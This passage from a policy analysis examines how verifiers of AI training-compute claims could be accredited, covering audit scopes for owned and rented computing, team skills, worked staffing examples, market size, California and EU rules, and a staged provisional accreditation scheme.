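Workload scopes would also put boundaries where developers are most likely to omit jobs. In reinforcement learning, the same job may switch every few minutes between generating attempts and training on them. A job labelled "evaluation" may in fact save changed parameters. If one firm checked training and another checked inference, each could reasonably assume that the other had counted such a job. One lead auditor therefore needs to see all the jobs and decide which belong in the total.

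### Dividing by setting

The remaining option is to divide scopes by where the work took place, whether on one site the developer owns, on several, or on chips rented from a cloud provider.

Suppose an auditor who has spent years counting servers in clients' own data centers takes on a client that rents from a cloud provider. The client's main account is in order, but one of its subsidiaries has a second account, which the provider funded with free credits, so there are no payments to find. With that background, the auditor might never ask about subsidiaries. Neither the chip-hour estimate nor the token-count estimate would expose the mistake, because both omit the work done on the second account. This makes an omitted account harder to detect than a misread TPU name.

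Competence doesn't carry over in the other direction either. Someone who has only worked with cloud records may never have reconciled a register of serial numbers with deliveries, or checked whether servers picked in a building appear in it. Owned and rented computing therefore pass the test for separate scopes.

One owned site and several owned sites do not need separate scopes. An auditor at a single site already has to look for others, since an undeclared data center is among the most likely large omissions. A single-site scope would also depend on there being only one site, which the audit is supposed to establish. If the auditor found a second site, it would lose the right to issue the opinion, and probably the fee, so it would have a financial reason not to look.

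Some compute is neither clearly owned nor clearly rented. A developer may keep its own chips in a landlord's building, or a cloud company may build and run a data center for a single developer. These cases should be classified by which company holds the records showing how many chips there were and how long they ran, not by ownership.

### Two scopes, with metering on every team

The recommended division is by setting, reduced to two scopes.

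| | Developer-run computing | Provider-run computing |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records of chips and hours | The developer or a company in the same group | A separate company |
| Examples | The developer's own data centers, or its own chips in a landlord's building | Cloud rental, or a site that a cloud company runs for one developer |
| What the verifier must show it can do | Reconcile registers with deliveries, and test them against the servers in the building | Find every account, get usage records directly from the provider, and separate reserved chips from used ones |

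A developer that uses both needs a verifier with both scopes.

This boundary has a milder form of the single-site problem. The second data center that the developer in the invented example failed to mention was rented, so a verifier accredited only for developer-run computing could not have finished the job after finding it. The contract should therefore pay the verifier in full for work done up to that point. The verifier should also have to report the discovery to the accreditation body, which can compare it with what the next verifier finds.

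A firm could also earn both scopes by verifying only pre-training runs on Nvidia chips, without showing any knowledge of reinforcement learning or TPUs. The accreditation body should correct for this when it selects past verifications for file review. In each cycle, at least one should include a reinforcement-learning or synthetic-data phase, and one should involve a less familiar chip family if the verifier has such a client.

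Every audit team should be required to have someone skilled in electrical metering, but metering should not be a separate scope. Someone who can read job logs may not be able to spot a reversed current transformer, so the team needs to show this skill separately. However, no client needs an opinion on its electricity alone, and the team uses meter readings to check the claimed number of chips. If metering were a scope, a firm could leave it off its certificate and issue opinions without an energy check. When chips are rented, the provider owns the meters and may refuse to share the readings. The team should then record the refusal and state what evidence it used instead.

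### Who must hold which skill

The table marks who has to hold each skill. A mark in the last column means that a technical expert may supply it.

| Skill | Lead auditor personally | Any auditor on the team | Any team member, including a technical expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling records, analysing risk and judging materiality | Required | | |
| Deciding which jobs and phases count under the law that applies | Required | | |
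| Searching for undeclared sites, accounts and contracts | Required | | |
| Calculating the total both ways, and noticing if one estimate was the source of the other | Required | | |
| Knowing what a utilisation figure includes and leaves out | Required | | |
| Linking jobs, checkpoints and token counts into one run | | Required | |
| Estimating reinforcement-learning and synthetic-data phases | | Required | |
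| Testing asset registers on site (developer-run scope) | | Required | |
| Reading cloud contracts and usage records (provider-run scope) | | Required | |
| Finding the peak rate for a particular chip and number format | | | Required |
| Judging whether a utilisation figure is plausible for this run | | | Required |
| Checking electricity meters and their installation | | | Required |
| Interpreting attestation reports, if the developer offers them | | | Required |

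Every auditor also needs the skills in the first row, as in emissions trading. The independent reviewer must meet the whole lead auditor column.

The lead auditor column deliberately includes little engineering, because an expert can judge whether 40% utilisation is plausible as long as the lead auditor knows to ask what the figure covers.

Reinforcement learning is in the middle column for a different reason. An expert could do the calculation, but somebody first has to notice that a phase is missing, and experts answer only the questions the lead auditor gives them. This requirement may be hard to meet at first because engineers with this knowledge can earn far more working for a developer. If drafters have to relax one row temporarily, it should probably be this one, with the expert reading the job logs alongside the auditors.

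CBAM verifiers must list their technical experts when they apply for accreditation. A compute rule should require the same, because several verifiers might otherwise depend on the same two TPU engineers without anyone knowing. Those engineers could then repeat the same mistake in every audit they advised on.

### Staffing the invented claim

Suppose the invented developer ran its 10,000 chips in one data center of its own. The verifier would need the developer-run scope and could staff the job as follows.

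| Person | Main work |
|---|---|
| Lead auditor | Decides what belongs in the total, looks for undeclared capacity, and questions the experts |
| Compute auditor | Links the job logs, counts parameters and tokens, tests the asset register, and checks for later training phases |
| Accelerator expert | Confirms the dense peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and examines the 40% utilisation |
| Metering expert | Traces the meters, and compares 30.2 GWh with the claimed chips |
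| Independent reviewer | Reviews the complete file |

That is five people, although the experts may be needed for only a few days each. A lead auditor with all the skills in the first two columns would not need a separate compute auditor, and a single expert might cover both chips and meters. The job would then take three people, but with only one auditor it would have the same weakness as a one-person team in emissions verification, so the rule should require at least two auditors.

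European co-operation for Accreditation requires emissions verifiers to keep a record for each engagement showing that they analysed the competence it needed and chose a suitable team. The analysis must include the reviewer. A compute verifier could fill in the skills table with names and keep it as that record. The verifier would not be able to start until every row had a name.

### Rented chips at three sites

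Now suppose the developer owns no chips. It reports 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, including 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP from a reinforcement-learning stage. The main run used 6,000 chips at one site and 4,000 at another, all rented from the same provider. Then, in the reinforcement-learning stage, the model ran at the second site to generate attempts at tasks, and the developer trained it on those attempts at a third site, using TPUs from a different provider.

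The verifier now needs the provider-run scope, and the team grows to seven:

- a lead auditor
- an auditor for the first provider's two sites
- an auditor for the second provider, who also follows the reinforcement-learning stage from one provider to the other
- an expert on the chips at the first two sites
- a TPU expert
- a metering expert
- an independent reviewer

One accelerator expert would be enough if the verifier had tested that person on both chip families.

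The first auditor finds that the invoices for the first site cover 7,000 reserved chips, not 6,000. The extra 1,000 may have stood idle. If they ran for 90 days at the same utilisation as the rest, they performed another 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, almost a tenth of the claim. The auditor can determine which happened from the provider's usage record, but not from expertise in accelerators alone.

Auditors can easily undercount the reinforcement-learning stage because it is split between the two providers. The second site's records show a model generating text, which looks just like serving customers, which doesn't count as training. If the auditors worked separately, the first might exclude these jobs while the second counted only the training at the third site. For 1 trillion tokens, the total would then be too low by 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of the stage's compute. The second auditor should therefore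 ask where the third site's training data came from and match it to jobs at the second site.

Visiting the three buildings might achieve little, because a cloud provider's hall runs many customers' work and an auditor cannot see which chips each customer used. As with an airline, the team could instead visit the client's office and watch an engineer open each provider account. It could then ask both providers for their own lists of accounts belonging to the developer and its subsidiaries. The metering expert would request readings for the relevant halls but might not receive any.

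### Whether the market can support the scopes

A more elaborate system might have separate scopes for one owned site, several owned sites, rented computing and metering, each in its own cluster. The emissions system requires at least one witness audit per cluster, so six verifiers with four clusters each would need at least 24 audits in a five-year cycle, or about five a year. With two scopes, they would need at least 12.

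No official count of the potential clients has appeared. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* tells developers that they must notify the Commission about the most advanced models, but gives no total. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) refers to a "small number" of providers with such models. It also lists 21 companies that have signed the full code, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. That list is a poor substitute for a count because many of the signatories are too small to have trained a model above the threshold, and Meta, which has trained one, is missing.

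The best public figures, now somewhat dated, are from mid-2025, when Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more. Judging by their names, the models came from 12 developers. Epoch AI rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It often had to infer compute from a model's test scores, and when it tried this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

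The oldest of the 33 models on the list, GPT-4, came out in March 2023, so roughly 15 have come out each year. At that rate, a five-year cycle would include about 75 audits if each model needed one.

| | Four clusters | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Witness audits for six verifiers | 24 | 12 |
| Share of 75 audits | 32% | 16% |
| Average per developer, with 12 developers | 2 | 1 |

Witnessing a third of all audits is possible but excessive. In the earlier emissions example, the minimum was 4 witness audits out of 300 verifications. Witnessing one in six is still a lot, though perhaps appropriate for a new field where each audit opinion matters more than an opinion on the average factory.

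If six verifiers share twelve developers, each has two clients on average. If both of a verifier's clients rent their chips, the accreditation body can never watch it audit computing that developers run themselves, and the verifier would eventually lose that scope under the emissions rule on unused activity groups. With four clusters, most verifiers would have this problem with at least one.

So there are too few clients to support four scopes, let alone one for each chip family, but this is a much weaker objection to having two. Many developers use both their own chips and rented ones, and a compute rule could let one witness audit of such a developer count for both scopes, provided the assessors watch both parts of the work. The number of verifiers would also adjust, since firms without clients have little reason to pay for accreditation. The safety chapter was drafted on the assumption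 that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. If the true number is five, three verifiers would be plenty, and they would need only six witness audits per cycle.

Demand is also likely to grow. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 foundation models above it by the end of 2028. From Epoch AI's count of 33, that would be roughly 20 to 80 new models a year, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of model. For California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 (10 in its low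 scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030.

These projections could be too low or too high. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A law that required a new opinion after each large round of further training would create more audits than the model count suggests. But the Commission could also raise the threshold and remove most of the clients at once.

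Developers of models just below the threshold may also want an audit. Besides the 33, Epoch AI listed 22 models that it believed to be under 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently rule out as exceeding it. Their developers do not have to hire a verifier, but a verifier's opinion would be one way to show a sceptical regulator that a model falls outside the rules.

Scheduling witness audits would be harder than in emissions trading, where reports are due on the same date every year. Article 52 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. The notice could therefore come in any month. The audits described above take longer than two weeks, so the verifier's opinion would have to come after the notice. Because the notice goes to the Commission and not to an accreditation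 body, verifiers would have to tell their accreditation body about each new contract as they sign it, or the assessors would miss the few audits available to watch.

Verifiers may run short of qualified lead auditors before they run short of clients. Each audit requires a lead auditor and an equally qualified reviewer, so six verifiers need at least 12 such people. If the six did 15 audits a year between them, each person would lead or review two or three, which is manageable. But auditors must take breaks from long-standing clients, so the verifiers would need more than 12. A seventh verifier would add no capacity if it hired its lead auditors from the other six.

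## Accrediting the first compute verifiers and keeping them competent

In emissions trading, an accreditation body watches a verifier's staff at work because it cannot judge the verifier from its staff list alone. The first compute verifiers will have no work to observe, so somebody has to let them start before they have shown that they are competent, and has to be able to stop them if they work badly.

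### The procedure for an applicant

The European Commission's accreditation rules for the carbon border levy, CBAM, set out the procedure step by step. The applicant chooses the activity groups it wants and sends the accreditation body:

- its competence criteria, and the results of evaluating its staff against them
- a list of its technical experts and key staff
- its verification procedures and a description of its quality management system
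- its process for staying impartial, with the relevant records
- any evidence that it has already applied the relevant international standard.

A compute verifier could prepare most of this before it had any clients. The evaluation results would be the least convincing part unless someone outside the firm set the test.

Assessors then visit the applicant's office, where they read a sample of its internal verification files and check that it follows its procedures. They also watch a representative number of its staff verify companies' reports. They then give the applicant a list of non-conformities (failures to meet the rules). The applicant must correct these, or explain how it will, by a date the accreditation body sets. If the response is inadequate, the body can demand more or return to check whether anything has changed.

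The European Commission's 2012 guidance note on accreditation bodies requires people in the body other than the assessors to make the final decision. An assessor who has spent weeks helping an applicant understand its mistakes may want it to succeed, so this separation seems worth keeping even in a small organisation.

If the decision is favourable, the body issues a certificate showing the scope, the start and expiry dates and the documents it used in the assessment. Under the CBAM rules, the first yearly surveillance must take place within 12 months and includes an office assessment, which can be virtual, and more observation of staff. The body can also carry out an extraordinary assessment at any time, and it has three months to deal with a complaint about a verifier.

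At least once a year, the public authority must tell the accreditation body what it found when it checked companies' reports and the verifiers' opinions on them. If the authority found that a verifier had broken the rules, the accreditation body must treat that finding as a complaint. A compute rule needs the same reporting requirement. For example, a regulator that discovers an undeclared data center should tell the body that accredited the verifier who missed it.

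Before the certificate expires, the accreditation body reassesses the verifier. In EA-6/03, European co-operation for Accreditation requires the body to confirm that its witness audits and file reviews have covered the verifier's whole scope, and to witness at least one verification in a technical activity group.

EA-6/03 also requires verifiers to keep their records for at least ten years. That would be useful for compute verification, because a new model's total may include compute that the developer used to train weights years earlier.

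### Starting without clients

EA-6/03 recommends that the accreditation body carry out at least one witness audit in each cluster and one file review in each activity group before accrediting a new applicant. If an applicant cannot meet these conditions, for example because it has no clients, the body may accredit it after an office assessment that includes a competence assessment. In the competence assessment, the assessors interview staff or examine the firm's records of how it evaluated them.

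The verifier must announce all its verification work early enough for assessors to watch "the first (or one of the first)" in each cluster and to review a file in the other groups. If the first witness audit reveals non-conformities, the accreditation body may begin to suspend or withdraw the accreditation.

This is a sensible solution to a circular problem, and it probably works well for a new cement verifier, because the assessors have seen many cement audits and can ask good questions in an interview. But neither the assessors nor the first compute verifiers would have seen a compute audit. A fluent engineer could answer interview questions about utilisation very well and still, during an audit, never ask for the contract that reveals a second site.

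The phrase "one of the first" is also too loose for compute audits. If six verifiers share 15 audits a year, each does two or three, so an accreditation body that waited for a verifier's third audit could let that verifier issue opinions unobserved for most of a year. A compute rule should require assessors to observe each verifier's first audit in each scope.

CBAM's verification rules cover emissions from 1 January 2026, the day the accreditation rules began to apply, so nobody could have verified a full year under them by then. CBAM starts with experienced verifiers by letting those already accredited for the corresponding emissions trading groups apply for an extension, as described earlier. The CBAM text has no express exception for applicants without clients like the one in EA-6/03.

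### Finding something to extend

An emissions verifier that moves into CBAM still checks cement works, often with the same auditors. No existing accreditation covers work as similar to checking training compute, but four kinds of organisation have part of what is needed.

| Starting point | What carries over | What the body would still have to test |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions verifier | Tracing figures to records, judging materiality, checking meters, independent review | Job logs, chips, cloud records and both ways of calculating compute |
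| Certifier of AI management systems | Some knowledge of AI and of developers' internal controls | Auditing a quantity, and almost all the calculations |
| Accounting firm | Contracts, purchases, subsidiaries and undisclosed accounts | Everything specific to chips and training |
| Group that evaluates AI models | Knowledge of large models and how developers work | Audit method, sampling, and often the whole management system |

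Emissions verifiers are the best starting point because their procedures already fit the task. If one applied to check compute, the accreditation body could reasonably accept its system for independent review, conflicts of interest and record-keeping after a short check. But it should not count the verifier's existing technical competence, except perhaps in electrical metering. Otherwise, a verifier that has audited factories for twenty years might receive a compute scope because of its reputation.

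ISO/IEC 17029, the general standard for organisations that validate or verify claims, could provide the common framework. It applies beyond greenhouse gases but leaves the rules for each field to a separate programme. Somebody would therefore have to write the compute programme, including the competence criteria, before an accreditation body could use the standard to accredit compute verifiers.

Model-evaluation groups are at a disadvantage under CBAM's approach because they may have no accreditation to extend. This matters because they may employ some of the few people who can tell when a training log looks wrong. They would need to qualify under the exception for applicants without clients or supply experts to an accredited firm.

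### Assessing the assessors

Article 59 of the European Commission's verification regulation requires assessors to know the emissions rules and the relevant standards. They must also know about data auditing, from training or through access to someone with knowledge and experience of it. A lead assessor must also have shown they can lead an assessment team.

These requirements are lighter than those for auditors, who need their own knowledge and experience of data auditing. The assessment team partly compensates for this. The European Commission's 2012 guidance requires at least one member to know about emissions monitoring relevant to the scope, and it allows the team to bring in technical experts, who work under the lead assessor. The accreditation body must also record which scopes each assessor and expert is competent to assess. It observes its assessors on site, generally every three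 years.

This flexibility would help at first for compute. An experienced emissions assessor could lead the team and judge the applicant's procedures, alongside one expert on training runs and another on data-center power. But a lead assessor, like a lead auditor, may be unable to judge the experts' work, so an experienced assessor on the team should also be able to pass the lead auditor's technical test.

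Finding impartial experts may be harder than finding competent ones. The obvious candidates work for developers, who would be the applicant's clients, or for other verifiers, who would be its competitors. Public supercomputing centres are a better source. Their staff have handled job schedulers, failed chips and power meters for years, and most have no stake in which firm audits a commercial developer. The accreditation body can hire them individually for a few days, which the guidance does not count as subcontracting.

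There may be only three to six verifiers, so training compute assessors in every EU country would make little sense. The CBAM rules already let an applicant go to another country's accreditation body if the one in its own country does not offer the service. Applicants from outside the EU can choose any accreditation body that offers it. A compute rule could use the same provisions to concentrate the work in one or two bodies.

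Reviewing the first accreditation body is a second starting problem. In the EU, accreditation bodies review one another, and a body with an unsatisfactory review has to stop work under the CBAM rules until it passes. If only one body assesses compute verifiers, it has no experienced peers to review it. CBAM automatically exempted bodies from review for up to four years if they had already passed an emissions trading review. This was reasonable for a closely related field, but copying it for compute would leave the first body's technical work unchecked when it was most likely to make mistakes. A small outside panel could instead watch one of the body's first assessments and read the complete file.

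### Suspension, withdrawal and reduction of scope

An accreditation body has three main sanctions. Suspension stops a verifier temporarily, withdrawal ends its accreditation, and a reduction of scope removes some of its accredited activities. The CBAM rules specify when the body has a choice.

| Situation | What the body does |
|---|---|
| The verifier does not meet the requirements | May use any of the three sanctions |
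| It seriously breaches the rules, repeatedly fails to meet them, or breaks the body's specific conditions | Must suspend it or reduce its scope |
| It does not fix the problem that led to a suspension | Must withdraw the accreditation |
| A manager or a member of its verification staff is found guilty of fraud | Must withdraw the accreditation |
| It intentionally gives false information or conceals information | Must withdraw the accreditation |

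The decision takes effect on the day the body notifies the verifier. The verifier can appeal, but the rules contain no provision for postponing the sanction during an appeal.

Most competence failures would probably fall into the first row, where the body could decide to do nothing. Suppose a compute verifier lets an untested auditor decide which jobs belong in the total, and the total happens to be right. One body might treat this as a serious breach and another as a paperwork lapse. Under a compute rule, using someone in a role the verifier has not approved them for should count as a serious breach.

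The best-known suspensions come from the UN's Clean Development Mechanism, whose Executive Board suspended the Norwegian firm DNV in November 2008 and the British arm of SGS in September 2009, after spot checks. According to press reports, DNV had assigned work to staff without the right qualifications, and SGS could not show that its staff had vetted projects properly or were qualified to do so. Both firms regained their accreditation within a few months. Because these accounts are secondhand, a drafter should check the Board's meeting reports for the exact findings before citing either case as a precedent.

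DNV and SGS were large, long-established certification firms, so experience in related fields evidently did not guarantee adequate control of who did the work. This is a good reason to be careful with extensions. The cases also suggest that an accreditation body can find competence problems by checking a firm's records, without first proving that one of the firm's opinions was wrong.

Regulators may hesitate to suspend a verifier when there are only a few. Suppose three verifiers share 15 audits a year, and each audit takes three months. If one is suspended for three months, it will have one or two audits in progress and will be unable to start one or two more. This would inconvenience the developers being audited without causing a crisis. A suspension could be more disruptive in emissions trading, where nearly all reports are due on 31 March, because suspending a verifier in February could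 affect most of its clients at once.

Still, a developer should not have to wait because its verifier has been suspended. The rule could require the suspended firm to hand its evidence to another verifier, which would decide how much of the work to repeat. When the problem is limited, reducing the firm's scope is often a better sanction than suspending it. A firm that repeatedly misses rented accounts could lose its accreditation for provider-run data centers but keep auditing those that developers run themselves.

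An auditor whose mistake gets a verifier suspended could start work at a competitor the next month. The competitor must evaluate the auditor and should also have to ask the accreditation body whether earlier assessments recorded any problems with that person's work.

### What AI audit laws require of auditors

California's two new laws contain several parts of an accreditation system, but neither one requires anybody to watch an auditor work. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text and its earlier versions, describes a registry of AI auditors. To register, an auditor must provide:

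- its name and contact details
- the state laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of its services in no more than 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, with the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods.

Auditors disclose their credentials when they register, but an auditor with no accreditation can apparently leave that item blank. The state must also publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. Clients can use what auditors say about themselves to compare firms, but it proves very little.

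AB 1405 requires the people assigned to an audit to have, together, the knowledge, skills and abilities to perform it competently, including any specialised expertise. But nobody has to test their competence before the auditor registers. The state's Government Operations Agency can investigate after receiving a report of a violation, and a violation is grounds for removal from the registry once the auditor has had a chance to correct or contest it. Licensed accountants meet this requirement if they follow their own professional standards, which require competence but were not written for audits of training runs.

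One clause requires registered auditors to comply with any further professional standards the agency adopts, including standards of competence. The agency could perhaps use this clause to introduce a practical test without another law.

Whether AB 1405 covers an audit of a compute claim depends on how the verifier defines the job. The law applies to audits of "internal controls, processes, or systems" necessary for compliance with state law. A developer needs some process for counting its compute to know whether SB 53 applies to it, so an audit of that process might qualify, though an opinion on the total alone probably would not. An earlier version of the bill covered only audits required by state statute, which would have excluded compute audits because no California statute requires them. From January 2029, an unregistered firm may not conduct a covered audit, so a compute verifier working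 in California would be wise to register despite the uncertainty.

SB 813 comes closer to assessing competence. Under the law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency can designate an AI auditor as an independent verification organisation. Applicants must submit their proposed methods, qualifications that demonstrate their competence, and documents the agency can use to check the application. When writing the designation criteria, the agency must consider whether applicants have staff with "sufficient technical expertise". It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and the grounds it must consider include conduct that calls an organisation's competence into question.

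Under this law, a public body judges the applicant, but it could do so entirely from documents, because the law does not require interviews, practical tests or observation. The law doesn't create activity scopes either. Unless the agency adds them, a firm that is excellent at testing cyber risks could hold the same designation as one that can reconstruct a training run.

SB 813 mainly concerns expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model, not in checking compute totals. A designated organisation could offer to check compute, but its designation would be almost no evidence that it is able to. The law also does not require developers to hire a designated organisation.

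Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September 2026, brought the start forward. The agency must publish its requirements and criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the opening date for the auditor registry. The later date is probably right, since Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* also gives it. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the order also asked for advice on placing verification organisations inside developers' laboratories.

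The recommendations, which arrived in November, would require independent testing and verification at all stages of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California would license the verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lacked enough technical expertise. The panel also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire them, a change similar to one in the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors.

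These are recommendations, and legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026. One recommendation would require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which would be a new kind of compute claim. A verifier could not simply reuse its training-compute criteria to check it, because the European guidelines exclude research that only taught the developer something, whereas California might want to count those jobs if AI systems carried them out.

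The British government has begun with the profession rather than with firms. In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, it plans a voluntary code of ethics and a skills and competencies framework, which could later support certification or registration of individuals. A compute rule could follow the same order, since a skills framework has to exist before anyone can be tested against it. The roadmap covers AI assurance in general and does not require anyone to check a compute total.

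*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should withstand deception by the developer. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can provide, so they could help a regulator decide how deeply to check a compute claim, but not whether a particular auditor is competent to work at that level.

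### A staged start for compute

The first verifiers could start with provisional accreditation and earn full accreditation by passing a series of stages. This proposal builds on EA-6/03's exception for firms without clients and adds two kinds of evidence that emissions accreditation does not normally use.

| Stage | What the verifier may do | What it needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Issue no opinions | An office assessment, individual tests and a team exercise on a past run |
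| Provisional accreditation | Issue opinions marked as provisional | A witnessed first audit in each scope, one paired audit, and a review of every file |
| Full accreditation | Issue ordinary opinions in the scopes it has completed | Nothing further, but the usual surveillance applies |

Examiners could test a verifier with an exercise based on a finished training run. A public supercomputing centre could provide the run's job logs, contracts, meter readings and chip register. Examiners would alter a copy of these records, for example by removing an account or adding a circular utilisation figure. The verifier's whole team, including the experts and the independent reviewer, would then audit the altered records for a week or two. Someone playing the developer's engineer would answer questions truthfully but volunteer nothing.

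The individual test described earlier checks whether a person can find errors in a file. The team exercise also checks whether the lead auditor asks for the right files and listens to the experts. The assessors can score the exercise fairly because they know every planted error. They should go through one themselves before assessing anyone else.

Public runs are smaller than the largest commercial ones, and a centre's staff may keep tidier records than a developer working under time pressure. Passing the exercise should therefore allow a verifier only to start work under observation.

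**Paired audits.** Two provisional verifiers would audit the same claim separately and send their findings to the accreditation body before comparing them. One of them would issue the opinion. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The first has found 8 of the second's 10 errors, or 80%, while the second has found 8 of the first's 12, or 67%. A standard estimate of the true number is

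12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

Together the verifiers found 14 different errors, and there is probably about one more that both missed. The calculation assumes, not quite correctly, that the two teams work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. If both teams overlook a well-hidden data center, the estimate will not reveal it. With so few errors, one more match would also change the result noticeably. The accreditation body would learn more from discussing why one team found an error and the other did not.

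If six verifiers share 15 audits a year, assigning teams from two verifiers to every audit would double the work for lead auditors and reviewers, who are already scarce. Pairing verifiers on only three audits would include all six once and raise the total from 15 jobs to 18. The developer should not have to pay for the second team, since its purpose is to test the verifiers. A charge on all accredited verifiers would spread the cost, though they would presumably pass it on.

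Assessors learn little from a paired audit or ordinary observation if the developer's report contains very few errors, so the exercise has to come first.

**Moving to full accreditation.** Provisional accreditation should last two years, with a one-year extension for firms with too few clients. At two or three audits a year, a typical verifier could complete two witnessed audits in about ten months, and one of them could also be its paired audit. The accreditation body should grant full accreditation one scope at a time, so a verifier whose clients all rent their chips doesn't have to wait for a client that owns a data center.

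The provisional stage also sets an end date for the lower reviewer standard suggested earlier. By the time a verifier applies for full accreditation, it should have a reviewer who has successfully led a real audit or the team exercise.

Developers could advertise a provisional opinion as if it were an ordinary one, so the opinion itself should state its status. The regulator should remain free to ask for more evidence when the total is close to a threshold. If a provisional verifier fails to qualify, another verifier should re-examine the opinions it issued, which would number only about five after two years.
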